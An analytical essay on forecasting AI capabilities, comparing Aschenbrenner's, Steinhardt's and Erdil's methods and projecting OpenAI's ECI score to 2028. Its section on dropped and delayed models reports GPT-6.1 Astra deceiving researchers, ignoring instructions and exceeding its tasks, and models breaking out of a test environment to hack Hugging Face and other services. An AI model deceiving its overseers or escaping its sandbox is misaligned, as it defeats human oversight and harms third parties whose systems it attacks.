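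OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-6 Astra fit that forecast. The company credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Greg Brockman, its president, said the model was trained in OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for training), according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The number of chips alone doesn't determine the amount of compute, which also depends on how long the run lasted and how efficiently the chips worked.

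The compute required rules out the projection based on version numbers. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so two more generations at 100-fold each would put GPT-6 at 2 × 10²⁹. If 100,000 chips each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, that run would take 63 years. A 90-day run at the same speed would use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1.6 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's trend implied an increase of 1.7 orders of magnitude by September 2026. The assumed speed and duration are only illustrative, but they show that his compute forecast could still be roughly on course while the forecast based on version numbers is too high by a factor of hundreds.

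OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. It also claims the best results so far in computer use, which was on Aschenbrenner's list of unhobblings. There is also some evidence that the underlying model improved, not just its use of written-out reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without written-out reasoning in a range that includes the 30 minutes the researchers had expected only by the end of the decade. Post-training may have contributed to this too, so it doesn't prove that pretraining has recovered.

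None of these results shows that Astra can do a researcher's job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the top two models on the ECI, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and a newer version of Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra. Aschenbrenner had predicted an agent that could complete projects lasting weeks on its own. OpenAI's October figure of 35% success on research tasks of four to eight hours falls far short of that.

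Leopold Aschenbrenner's AGI prediction in his essay *Situational Awareness* still has until the end of 2027 to come true. A scorecard with the same main title, published in 2026, graded eight of the essay's major predictions in the middle of that year. It found three on track, two open, two too early to judge, and one clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade. The scorecard was drafted with help from AI, and counting its verdicts gives lesser predictions the same weight as the AGI claim.

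The remaining claims deserve separate grades, as Alexander's did. Someone could estimate whether training compute has risen by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude since GPT-4, if developers disclose enough. Judging whether a model works like a remote employee requires a test such as Epoch AI's, with longer projects and a pass mark fixed in advance. It is harder to grade whether the second leap in ability equals the first, because Aschenbrenner measured the effective compute behind the first leap in orders of magnitude but described the change in ability mostly in school years.

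### Steinhardt's GPT-2030

Steinhardt's 2023 forecast avoids version numbers by describing "GPT2030", a hypothetical model with the abilities he projected for large language models in 2030, whatever its developer calls it. He used a different method for each property and gave ranges for the main numbers. The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would miss half of them, and he thought his were probably too narrow.

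To project the model's skills, he combined current scores, their recent rate of improvement and Metaculus forecasts. He expected GPT2030 to be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics, but to need people to choose the direction of research and evaluate the results. He proposed testing its mathematics by giving five random theorem statements from the Electronic Journal of Combinatorics to the model and to the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego. He gave a 50% chance that the model would solve more than the median professor and take less time than is typical on those it solves.

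This projection is much easier to judge than a comparison with a high school student. Astra's results in mathematics and hacking suggest that the skills are arriving early, although benchmark scores can't replace the theorem test. One of the Metaculus forecasts it relied on proved too cautious within about a year. The forecast was a score of 92% on the MATH benchmark by 2025, but Aschenbrenner reported scores above 90% in June 2024.

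To project speed, Steinhardt timed the models of April 2023. GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute, close to the 380 he took as the speed of human thought, and GPT-3.5 produced 1,200. He expected larger models to run slower and better hardware to speed them up. After more than ten hours with the data, he was still very uncertain which effect would be larger, and guessed 5 times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20. A developer could also give up some total output to run fewer copies much faster, up to 125 times human speed at five times the cost.

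In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ran about ten times as fast as the original GPT-4, which is roughly ten times Steinhardt's figure for human speed. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a small model, so whether his forecast has come true depends on which models count. Words per minute has also become a worse measure of working speed, because reasoning models may write thousands of words before they answer.

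His estimate of the number of copies has the clearest derivation. A developer that can afford to train a model also has the chips to run many copies of it, so he asked how much thinking the training compute would buy:

1. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and uses 3.5 × 10¹¹ to produce a token. The same compute would therefore produce about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens.
2. At 500 tokens a minute, his estimate for a person, that is about 3,400 years of thinking.
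3. For 2030 he projected a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about 33,000 times GPT-3's.
4. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, model size should grow with the square root of compute. The cost per token then grows equally fast, so the amount of thinking also rises with the square root, or about 180-fold.
5. GPT-3 was about four times larger than it should have been for its compute, which adds a factor of 4 and brings the total to 2.5 million years.
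6. Developers may run short of training data, so he lowered the 180-fold increase to about 100-fold.

He estimates 1.8 million years, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million. The rounded inputs produce closer to 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with the range. An output of 1.8 million years would be enough to run 1.8 million copies for a year at human speed, or for 2.4 months at five times human speed.

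Nobody can check the 2030 figure yet, but its growth rate looks modest. Steinhardt guessed that GPT-4's compute would be enough for 130,000 years of work, so reaching 1.8 million requires growth of about 1.5 times a year. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026. That figure covers the whole world rather than one developer's training cluster, and larger models use up some of the growth. Even so, the number of copies seems more likely to exceed his central estimate than fall short of it.

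Steinhardt's projected training run of 10²⁸ FLOP for GPT2030 is 2.7 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. Aschenbrenner expected an increase of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, so their compute forecasts differ by only a few years. They disagreed more about what that compute would make possible. Steinhardt's very rough guess was that GPT2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it, while Aschenbrenner expected weeks of independent work by 2027. METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, or two working days. This doesn't measure unattended work, but it fits Steinhardt's forecast better than Aschenbrenner's.

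## Allowing for what past generations cannot show

Aschenbrenner and Steinhardt could both start from something measurable, such as training compute or a score on a mathematics test. For a skill that every earlier generation lacked, a forecaster has only scores of zero and so has no trend to extend. Even a curve that fits past scores well can't show whether a company will cancel its next model, rename it or let only a few customers use it.

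### Skills that no earlier model had

In 2016 the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng published a table in Harvard Business Review of what AI could and couldn't do. Erdil points out that it doesn't mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the skills people cared about most by 2025. Ng was describing the systems of his time, not making a forecast, but a forecaster who had projected each entry forward would have expected better versions of those systems and no chatbots that write software.

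By Erdil's account, economists' descriptions of AI have failed more than once because they assumed that future AI would be the same kind of thing, only better. In 2013 Frey and Osborne argued that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules, but deep learning then produced systems whose workings no programmer had specified. Other economists described AI as a "prediction machine", which suited the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the generative models that followed. Both descriptions were reasonable when they were written.

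Erdil finds the same assumption in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation has four steps:

1. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages.
2. Automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those, a figure that comes from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
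3. On these tasks, automation saves about 30% of the labour cost. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the total falls by 15%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives 0.69%.

Erdil converts the 15% saving into a 17.6% rise in productivity and gets 0.8%. He accepts this as a reasonable estimate for slightly better language models, but objects to keeping the list of tasks fixed for ten years. If, for illustration, new skills raised the 20% to 60% and the 23% to 50%, the same 15% saving on each task would give 4.5%, more than six times the roughly 0.7% it gives with the original shares.

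### Starting from the task

Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do at all, he would ask how much computing the task takes, whether there is enough training data, and how expensive it is to tell the system whether it succeeded. A straight line through near-zero scores on robotics or remote work might put success decades or centuries away, and he doesn't think anyone should believe that projection.

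His reference point is the human brain, because it already performs these tasks. He lists four things that together should be enough to build a system that matches it:

- About 10¹⁵ operations per second while the system runs.
- About 10²⁴ operations of training, which is that speed for a billion seconds, or roughly the first 30 years of life.
- A learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit he takes from the size of the genome. An evolution-like search should be able to find it with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations.
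- As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.

In March 2025 he thought developers could already supply everything except the algorithm for most tasks. Since he couldn't say how much computation the search for it would take, he spread his uncertainty evenly over orders of magnitude, as Aschenbrenner had done. If developers had already used 10³⁰ operations, the top of his range, 15 orders of magnitude remained. He expected the total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which would cover 3 of those 15 orders of magnitude and give a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halved this to 10% in case the model was wrong, then argued that the real probability should be higher, because a developer can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

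This method has little track record. Its best-known example, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast, combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029, so it can't be judged yet. Erdil's forecast will be hard to judge even in 2030, because an event with a 10% or 20% chance usually doesn't happen. Both forecasts also depend on extrapolating a trend, the growth of computing. The even spread is a choice, and ending it at 10⁴⁰ instead of 10⁴⁵ would raise the chance from 20% to 30%.

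His comparison is also somewhat unfair to extrapolation. One of his examples is the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2012 asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years, and projected from their answers that getting there would take a century or more. Extending people's impressions is a weaker method than extending a measured trend such as METR's.

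The method may be more useful for predicting the order in which skills arrive than for predicting when they arrive. Erdil expects AI to do well first where it has plenty of data and where evolution hasn't given people an especially efficient algorithm. On that basis, scientific reasoning should come before movement and perception, although a well-known study of language models and jobs had treated scientific skill as something that makes a job harder to automate.

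### Grading a list from 2023

Forecasts made before the new skills arrived are a better test than a debate about methods. *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023), a LessWrong post by someone who works in field robotics, lists mostly intuitive guesses for each year and puts the chance of any one coming true at 40% to 70%. The author graded the predictions in January 2025 and again in January 2026. Combining the first grades for 2023 and 2024 with those for 2025 gives 19 predictions that were true or mostly true, 8 false or mostly false, and 5 debatable. Excluding the debatable ones, 70% came true, which is at the top of the stated range, though the author did the grading and admits that several predictions were trivial.

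The table grades the main predictions for 2026.

| Prediction for 2026 | Grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A GPT-6 or equivalent, two leaps beyond GPT-4, each as big as GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Foreseen | Claude Opus 4.6 passed this level in February, judged by time horizon |
| One model that both understands and generates text, pictures, sound and video | Foreseen too early | General models accept all of these, but OpenAI still sells image generation as a separate series |
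| Training by acting in simulated environments, including virtual machines | Foreseen | OpenAI trains agents by trial and reward in closed-off computer environments |
| General-purpose robots that do some useful work and that companies make at scale | Foreseen too early | By January 2026, only small deployments in car factories |
| Realistic video better than DALL-E 3's pictures, in clips under a minute | Foreseen too late | Google's Veo 2 had passed that quality by January 2025, according to a reader |
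| Progress appears to speed up again | Foreseen, for the wrong reason | METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic |

The first grade needs a calculation because the list defines GPT-6 by the size of the leaps, not by name. METR originally estimated time horizons of 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and five minutes for GPT-4, which is about 8.3 times as long. Two more increases of that size give about 5.8 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 fell a little short in late 2025, with about 4.8 hours on the old tasks, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The list's author also judged that Opus 4.5 was probably not yet equivalent to GPT-6. Time horizons mostly measure software work, so the grade might be lower for other skills.

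Before publication, a friend warned the author that the predictions for video were too low. The author raised them, but not by enough. However, the author was right not to expect full-length films by January 2026.

The list left out reasoning models, which its author later called "by far the biggest omission". OpenAI released o1 eleven months after the post. The author had expected more of the improvement to come from larger models, and models to update themselves daily from their own use. Neither happened, although the best models did get somewhat bigger. The list was still fairly accurate about what software agents would be able to do, because those predictions, like the terms of the image bet, didn't specify a method.

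The grades also fit Erdil's ordering, since programming arrived on time and robots didn't. This supports him only mildly, because robots were already visibly behind by March 2025.

One reader commented on a different kind of omission from the post, predicting that the leading companies would stop releasing their best models, probably in late 2024, because using a model privately would become worth more than selling access to it. Another reader gave safety as a further reason to hold a model back. The date was too early, and companies went on selling most of their strongest models. But in 2026 they cancelled, delayed or restricted several, mostly citing safety.

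### Models that developers dropped, delayed or restricted

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June 2026. At the end of September, Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reported that Google no longer planned to release it. In the meantime, Google had reorganized its AI lab, DeepMind, and several leaders of the Gemini models had left. No one could have predicted these changes from trends in benchmark scores.

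Google announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, in its place, but at first gave it only to selected partners. On 13 October it opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Five weeks later, Google replaced it in the Gemini app with Gemini 4 Neon, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). Jagran Josh is an Indian education site and not an ideal source for this.

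Although a forecast about Gemini 3.5 Pro would have failed, one that Google would roughly catch up with its rivals by the autumn would have done well. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on a combined index of benchmarks.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. In internal tests, though, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in The New York Times. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping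 Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, on 17 November. It did sell a lighter model called GPT-6.1 Sol, so anyone who had asked only whether OpenAI would release "GPT-6.1" could have argued for either answer.

OpenAI also limits what customers can do with the models it releases. It rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which means the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI reserved the strongest of these capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

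The gap between ability and access widened with GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI tightened the default limits and acknowledged that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Part of the reason, according to the safety document quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is that OpenAI had found the new models easier to trick into breaking their rules, so it changed which risky requests they refuse.

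The restriction applied to only one field. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also advertises better professional documents, coding and computer use, which subscribers got from the first day. A forecaster plotting the hacking score would have seen a clear leap, even though the release would have been a step back for a security researcher with an ordinary subscription.

### What the training pauses cost

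In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also attributes the pause to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Some work, including the largest planned runs, had still not restarted in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that month that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

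In September a model got limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI now trains these models without internet access and plans to keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

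The two pauses add up to 25 days. If all progress had stopped for that long and time horizons otherwise doubled every four months, the horizon would end up about 13% lower than without the pauses, which is much less than the uncertainty in one of METR's measurements. The real loss could be smaller, because some work continued, or larger, because the big run waited longer and training without the internet may be slower. A pause of a full year would remove three doublings, leaving the horizon at an eighth of what it would otherwise have been. A projection several years ahead can therefore ignore pauses like those of 2026 but needs a separate scenario for a long one.

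### Three probabilities instead of one

A forecaster can allow for all this by splitting the question "Will people be able to do X with this series?" into three parts:

P(the public can use X in this series) = P(X exists) × P(this series has X, if X exists) × P(the public can use it, if this series has X)

"Exists" means that some developer's model can do X by the deadline. Here are two examples for Google's Gemini series at the end of 2028. All the probabilities are illustrative.

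| Ability | Exists | A Gemini model has it, if it exists | The public can use it, if Gemini has it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a coherent full-length film from a prompt | 60% | 50% | 90% | 27% |
| Break into a fully protected computer system unaided | 80% | 70% | 20% | 11% |

In this example, the hacking ability is more likely to exist than the film-making one but less than half as likely to reach the public. The 80% chance that it exists matters most for security, because an ability can do damage without being on sale. The 11% chance that it reaches the public is the relevant figure for anyone planning a business around it.

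Each part needs its own evidence. For the first part, a trend is a good starting point if current models sometimes succeed. If they never do, the forecaster has to rely on questions like Erdil's about data and feedback. This is the case for GPT-6.2 Astra with fully protected systems. In tests by the security firm Irregular, no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges, so the 80% in the table can't come from a trend in those results.

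Whether a particular series will have an ability by the deadline depends partly on how far apart developers are. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about four months of each other, so if an ability appears a year before the deadline, most leading series will probably have it in time. The forecaster also has to allow for the series ending, as DALL-E did.

For the third, the developer's published risk thresholds are a useful guide, since OpenAI restricted hacking but not spreadsheet work. "The public" also needs a definition, because OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest mode only to subscribers who pay $500 a month.

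The second and third probabilities must each assume that the earlier parts have come true. In the hacking example, the chance that a Gemini model exists and has the ability is 80% × 70%, or 56%. A forecaster who enters 56% in the second column instead of 70% counts the chance of existence twice and gets a final probability of 9% instead of 11%. Forecasters can't estimate these probabilities from the 2026 cases, which made the news because something went wrong. A fair estimate would need a list of every model that developers had announced, including those released on time.

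The deadline affects the third probability too. Consumers waited 13 days for Argon after Google announced it, and OpenAI's customers waited about seven weeks for a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra. In a two-year forecast, delays this short matter only if the ability first appears in the last few weeks, but a restriction on hacking could easily last past the deadline.

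## Working out a projection from GPT-6

Three generations of the GPT series now have scores on the same scale, the ECI, which is enough to work through a projection with real numbers. The aim is to predict the score of OpenAI's best available model at the end of 2028, whatever it is called.

### The starting scores

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
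| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0 to 128.8 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | None, because it fixes the scale |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 166, later 169 | |

The first three scores come from a table that Epoch AI compiled in early September 2026. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two.

Epoch AI estimated Astra's score at 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), but had revised it to 169 by November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In between, it changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. Epoch AI also refits all the models together when new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it. Astra's revision is larger than usual and equals more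 than two months of progress at recent rates.

### A backtest from GPT-5

Suppose that a forecaster on the day of GPT-5's release wanted to predict GPT-6's score. GPT-5 had gained 23.8 points on GPT-4 in 877 days. GPT-6 Astra would come out 392 days later, a date the forecaster gets for free in this test. There are three obvious ways to do the sum:

1. Repeat the leap. 150.0 + 23.8 = 173.8.
2. Repeat the yearly rate since GPT-4. A gain of 23.8 points in 877 days is 9.9 a year, or 10.6 in 392 days, which gives 160.6.
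3. Repeat the yearly rate since GPT-4 Turbo. A gain of 22.4 points in 485 days is 16.9 a year, or 18.1 in 392 days, which gives 168.1.

| Method | Forecast | Error if Astra is at 169 | Error if Astra is at 166 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the leap | 174 | 5 too high | 8 too high |
| Rate since GPT-4 | 161 | 8 too low | 5 too low |
| Rate since GPT-4 Turbo | 168 | 1 too low | 2 too high |

The first two methods use the same pair of models but miss in opposite directions. They would agree only if GPT-6 had come 877 days after GPT-5, the same gap as between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It came in 45% of that time, so the second method predicts 45% of the previous gain, while the first predicts all of it. The actual gain, on the newer score, was 19 points, or 80% of the previous one. Although the gain was smaller, the series improved faster, at 17.7 points a year instead of 9.9.

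Epoch AI's 3-point revision also changed which of the two methods did worse, so this one backtest can't settle which is better. With Astra at 166, repeating the leap has the larger error, but with Astra at 169, projecting from the rate since GPT-4 does.

### What the April 2024 start owes to hindsight

The third method did best because it leaves out the slow year between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, when scores rose only 1.4 points in 392 days. Leaving out that flat stretch at the start makes the projected trend steeper.

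A good reason to drop it came only after GPT-5 was released, when Epoch AI reported that the best models had improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In August 2025 a forecaster had only hints of a change, such as METR's remark that time horizons might have grown faster since 2024, and could have started the line at any of several models.

| Start of the line | ECI | Points a year up to GPT-5 | Forecast for GPT-6 Astra |
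|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | 9.9 | 161 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 127.6 | 16.9 | 168 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | 14.8 | 166 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | 11.5 | 162 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 137.6 | 28.1 | 180 |

The forecasts range from 161 to 180. In 2025, a forecast that treated o1-mini as the first of a new kind of model would have been very accurate. Starting instead from o1, which came out three months after o1-mini, would have given a forecast 7 points too low.

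The scores themselves are less of a problem. Nobody could have run this backtest at the time, because Epoch AI launched the ECI after GPT-5's release. But in an early edition, whose newest models date from September 2025, Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at 125.7 and GPT-4 Turbo at 127.6, which gives the same three forecasts after rounding.

### Projecting to the end of 2028

Astra's release is 850 days, or 2.33 years, before 31 December 2028. The projection by date multiplies those 2.33 years by a yearly rate and adds the result to Astra's score.

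| Starting point | Points a year | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| A line fitted to the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 | 14.2 | 198 |
| Astra at 169, with Epoch AI's rate for reasoning models | 14 | 202 |
| Astra at 169, with a rate between Epoch AI's and that of the last leap | 16 | 206 |
| Astra at 169, with the rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 17.7 | 210 |

The first row starts from the trend line instead of from Astra, because a line through 13 models is less sensitive to one impressive release. The middle of the table is about 204, and adding 15 points a year to Astra's score gives the same result. Starting from the best model by any developer makes little difference. Bogaart and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, at 174, and adding 15 points a year to that gives 206.

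The projection by generation varies much more. The last two intervals between generations were 877 and 392 days. If OpenAI takes 877 days again, GPT-7 will come out on 27 January 2029, four weeks after the deadline, and the forecast will stay at 169. If it takes 392 days each time, GPT-7 will come out in September 2027 and GPT-8 in October 2028. Two more gains of 19 points would raise the forecast to 207, and two of 23.8 would raise it to 217. The forecast therefore ranges from 169 to 217, mostly because OpenAI's release schedule is a guess.

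The low end isn't believable either, because OpenAI keeps improving its models between whole numbers. In Lee's edition of the scores, GPT-5.6 Sol is at 162 and GPT-6 Astra at 166, so 12 of the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 came before the number changed. OpenAI has also improved on GPT-6 already. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, scores 5.2 percentage points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, at less than a third of the cost. For these reasons, the rest of the projection goes by date.

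### An error band around 204

The formula for a random walk with drift needs σ, which measures how far a year's gain typically falls from the average. OpenAI's best score rose by 1.4 points in the year or so to April 2024, by 19.5 in the next year and by 14.7 in the year after that. The standard deviation of all three gains is 9.3 points, or 3.4 without the slow first year. Two or three gains are too few to show which is closer to the true σ, so the projection uses 6, a compromise based on judgment.

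With h = 2.33 years ahead and m = 2.40 years of record since April 2024, the variance is

6² × (2.33 + 2.33²/2.40) + 2² ≈ 84 + 81 + 4 = 169

The 84 comes from future surprises, and the 81 from not knowing the true rate. The 4 allows for error in Astra's own score, since Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent top models extend about 3 points either way. The square root of the sum is 13 points. An 80% interval extends 1.28 times as far on each side, or about 17 points, which gives 187 to 221.

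The interval depends heavily on σ. It would be 194 to 214 with a σ of 3.4, and 178 to 230 with a σ of 9.3.

If progress fell back to 8 points a year, the pace before April 2024, OpenAI would reach 188, just inside the band. If progress sped up 1.9-fold, as METR estimated for Anthropic's internal models, Epoch AI's 14 points a year would become about 27 and OpenAI would reach 231, well outside the band. Fable 5.2 is some evidence for the faster scenario, because it is about 6 points above the fitted line, while none of the 13 models used to fit the line is much more than 2 points away from it. But Epoch AI changed its method between those models and Fable 5.2, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that the score is "just one data point".

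### What a score of 204 would mean in tasks

The simplest way to interpret a gain of 35 points is to compare it with familiar leaps between models. It is 1.8 times the leap from GPT-5 to GPT-6, or 1.5 times the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison, but they admit that people's impressions of models are vague and don't show which tasks a future model could do.

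Benchmarks give a more definite answer. In Epoch AI's early edition, GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% of a mock AIME, a competition for strong high school students. GPT-5 solved 91% of the mock AIME and 27% of the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was enough to go from solving almost none of the mock AIME to solving almost all of it. A 35-point gain could do the same for a test on which today's models score almost nothing.

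How far a score rises depends on the benchmark's slope. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and 0.21 for the original ARC-AGI puzzles. So a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives Astra's scores on three tests that resemble office work. Two models have scores on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol got 65.7% and Astra 72.6%, a rise of 0.32 in log-odds for about 4 ECI points, or 0.08 per point. Applying that slope to all three tests gives these rough projections:

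| Test | GPT-6 Astra | ECI 187 | ECI 204 | ECI 221 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, operating a computer | 72.6% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Agents' Last Exam, professional tasks | 59.3% | 86% | 96% | 99% |
| AutomationBench, automating a workflow | 41.4% | 75% | 92% | 98% |

The slope is the weakest part of this projection because it comes from one pair of models and one test. The 4-point gap between the models could easily be 8, which would halve the slope and lower the central projection for AutomationBench from 92% to 74%.

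Time horizons seem to offer a way to convert ECI points into a measure with no maximum. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's 50% time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. At 5 points per doubling, 35 points means 7 doublings, a 128-fold increase. If Astra's horizon is about 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May 2026, the 2028 model's would be about 2,050 hours, or a working year.

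That figure is less informative than it looks. The band from 187 to 221 converts to horizons from five weeks to more than ten years. The conversion rate is also uncertain. METR's current figures imply one doubling for every 4 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and at that rate the central case would be over three years. METR's horizons also don't carry over directly to other kinds of work.

Nobody has tested a model that scores anywhere near 204, so the meaning of that score is not settled. A saturated benchmark shows little about how far the top models exceed its difficulty. On ARC-AGI, for example, the formula predicts 99.3% for a model at 169 and over 99.9% for one at 187, 204 or 221.

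Small technical choices then start to matter. Epoch AI's method counts a perfect score as 99.9%. With ARC-AGI's slope, a model 33 points above the test's difficulty would be expected to score 99.9%, and one 44 points above would be expected to score 99.99%. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on where this cap is set. A model that scored 100% on every test would get no ECI, because Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

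So the top of the scale in 2028 will depend on benchmarks that Epoch AI hasn't added yet. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models had done well on them. A model that later solved such a benchmark could get too high a score until Epoch AI had more results.

GPT-6.2 Astra's skills are also uneven. When Lee put Astra at 166 overall, it scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. The 6-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress. The index also leaves out cost, but a company deciding whether to automate a job would care about Astra's lower price per task.

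### A forecast that can be judged

"I think there is an 80% chance that the best OpenAI model any paying customer can use without special approval on 31 December 2028, whatever its name, will have an ECI between 187 and 221. I put 10% below that range and 10% above it, with a median of 204. I will use the score shown on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page on 31 March 2029, rescaled if necessary so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing the index, or can't score OpenAI's best model, the forecast is void. I also put 75% on the same model scoring at least 90% on OSWorld 2.0, if OpenAI or an independent tester publishes a result by 31 March 2029."

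The three months after the deadline give Epoch AI time to test late releases. The 10% chance of a result below 187 includes the possibility that OpenAI shelves or restricts its strongest models. A seven-week delay would lower the projection by only about 2 points, but a year's delay would lower it by 15. The 75% is lower than the table of tasks suggests because OSWorld 2.0 may contain faulty tasks that no model can pass.

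### What should change the forecast in the next year

- OpenAI's best score at the end of 2027 should be about 189. If it is 180 or less, progress has probably returned to its old pace, and the median for 2028 should drop to about 188. A score of 200 would imply 23 points a year and move the median to about 223.
- From Fable 5.2's 174, a steady 15 points a year leads to a record of about 181 in May 2027. A record of 187 by then, from any developer, would fit the faster pace that METR estimated at Anthropic.
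- Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If growth fell below twofold for several quarters, the forecaster should lower the rate, though perhaps with a delay while developers use the chips they have.
- thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. A rating isn't a measurement of speed, so this should raise the forecast only if ECI scores also start to climb faster.
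- If Epoch AI revises Astra's score by more than 3 points, the forecaster should redo the sums from the new figure. If the top models have few scores left between 10% and 90%, the interval should be wider.
- With 10 more ECI points, a model should score about 61% on AutomationBench. If it stays near 41%, the forecast for the index can stand but the translation into tasks should be more cautious.
- A model called GPT-7 shouldn't change the forecast until it has a score.
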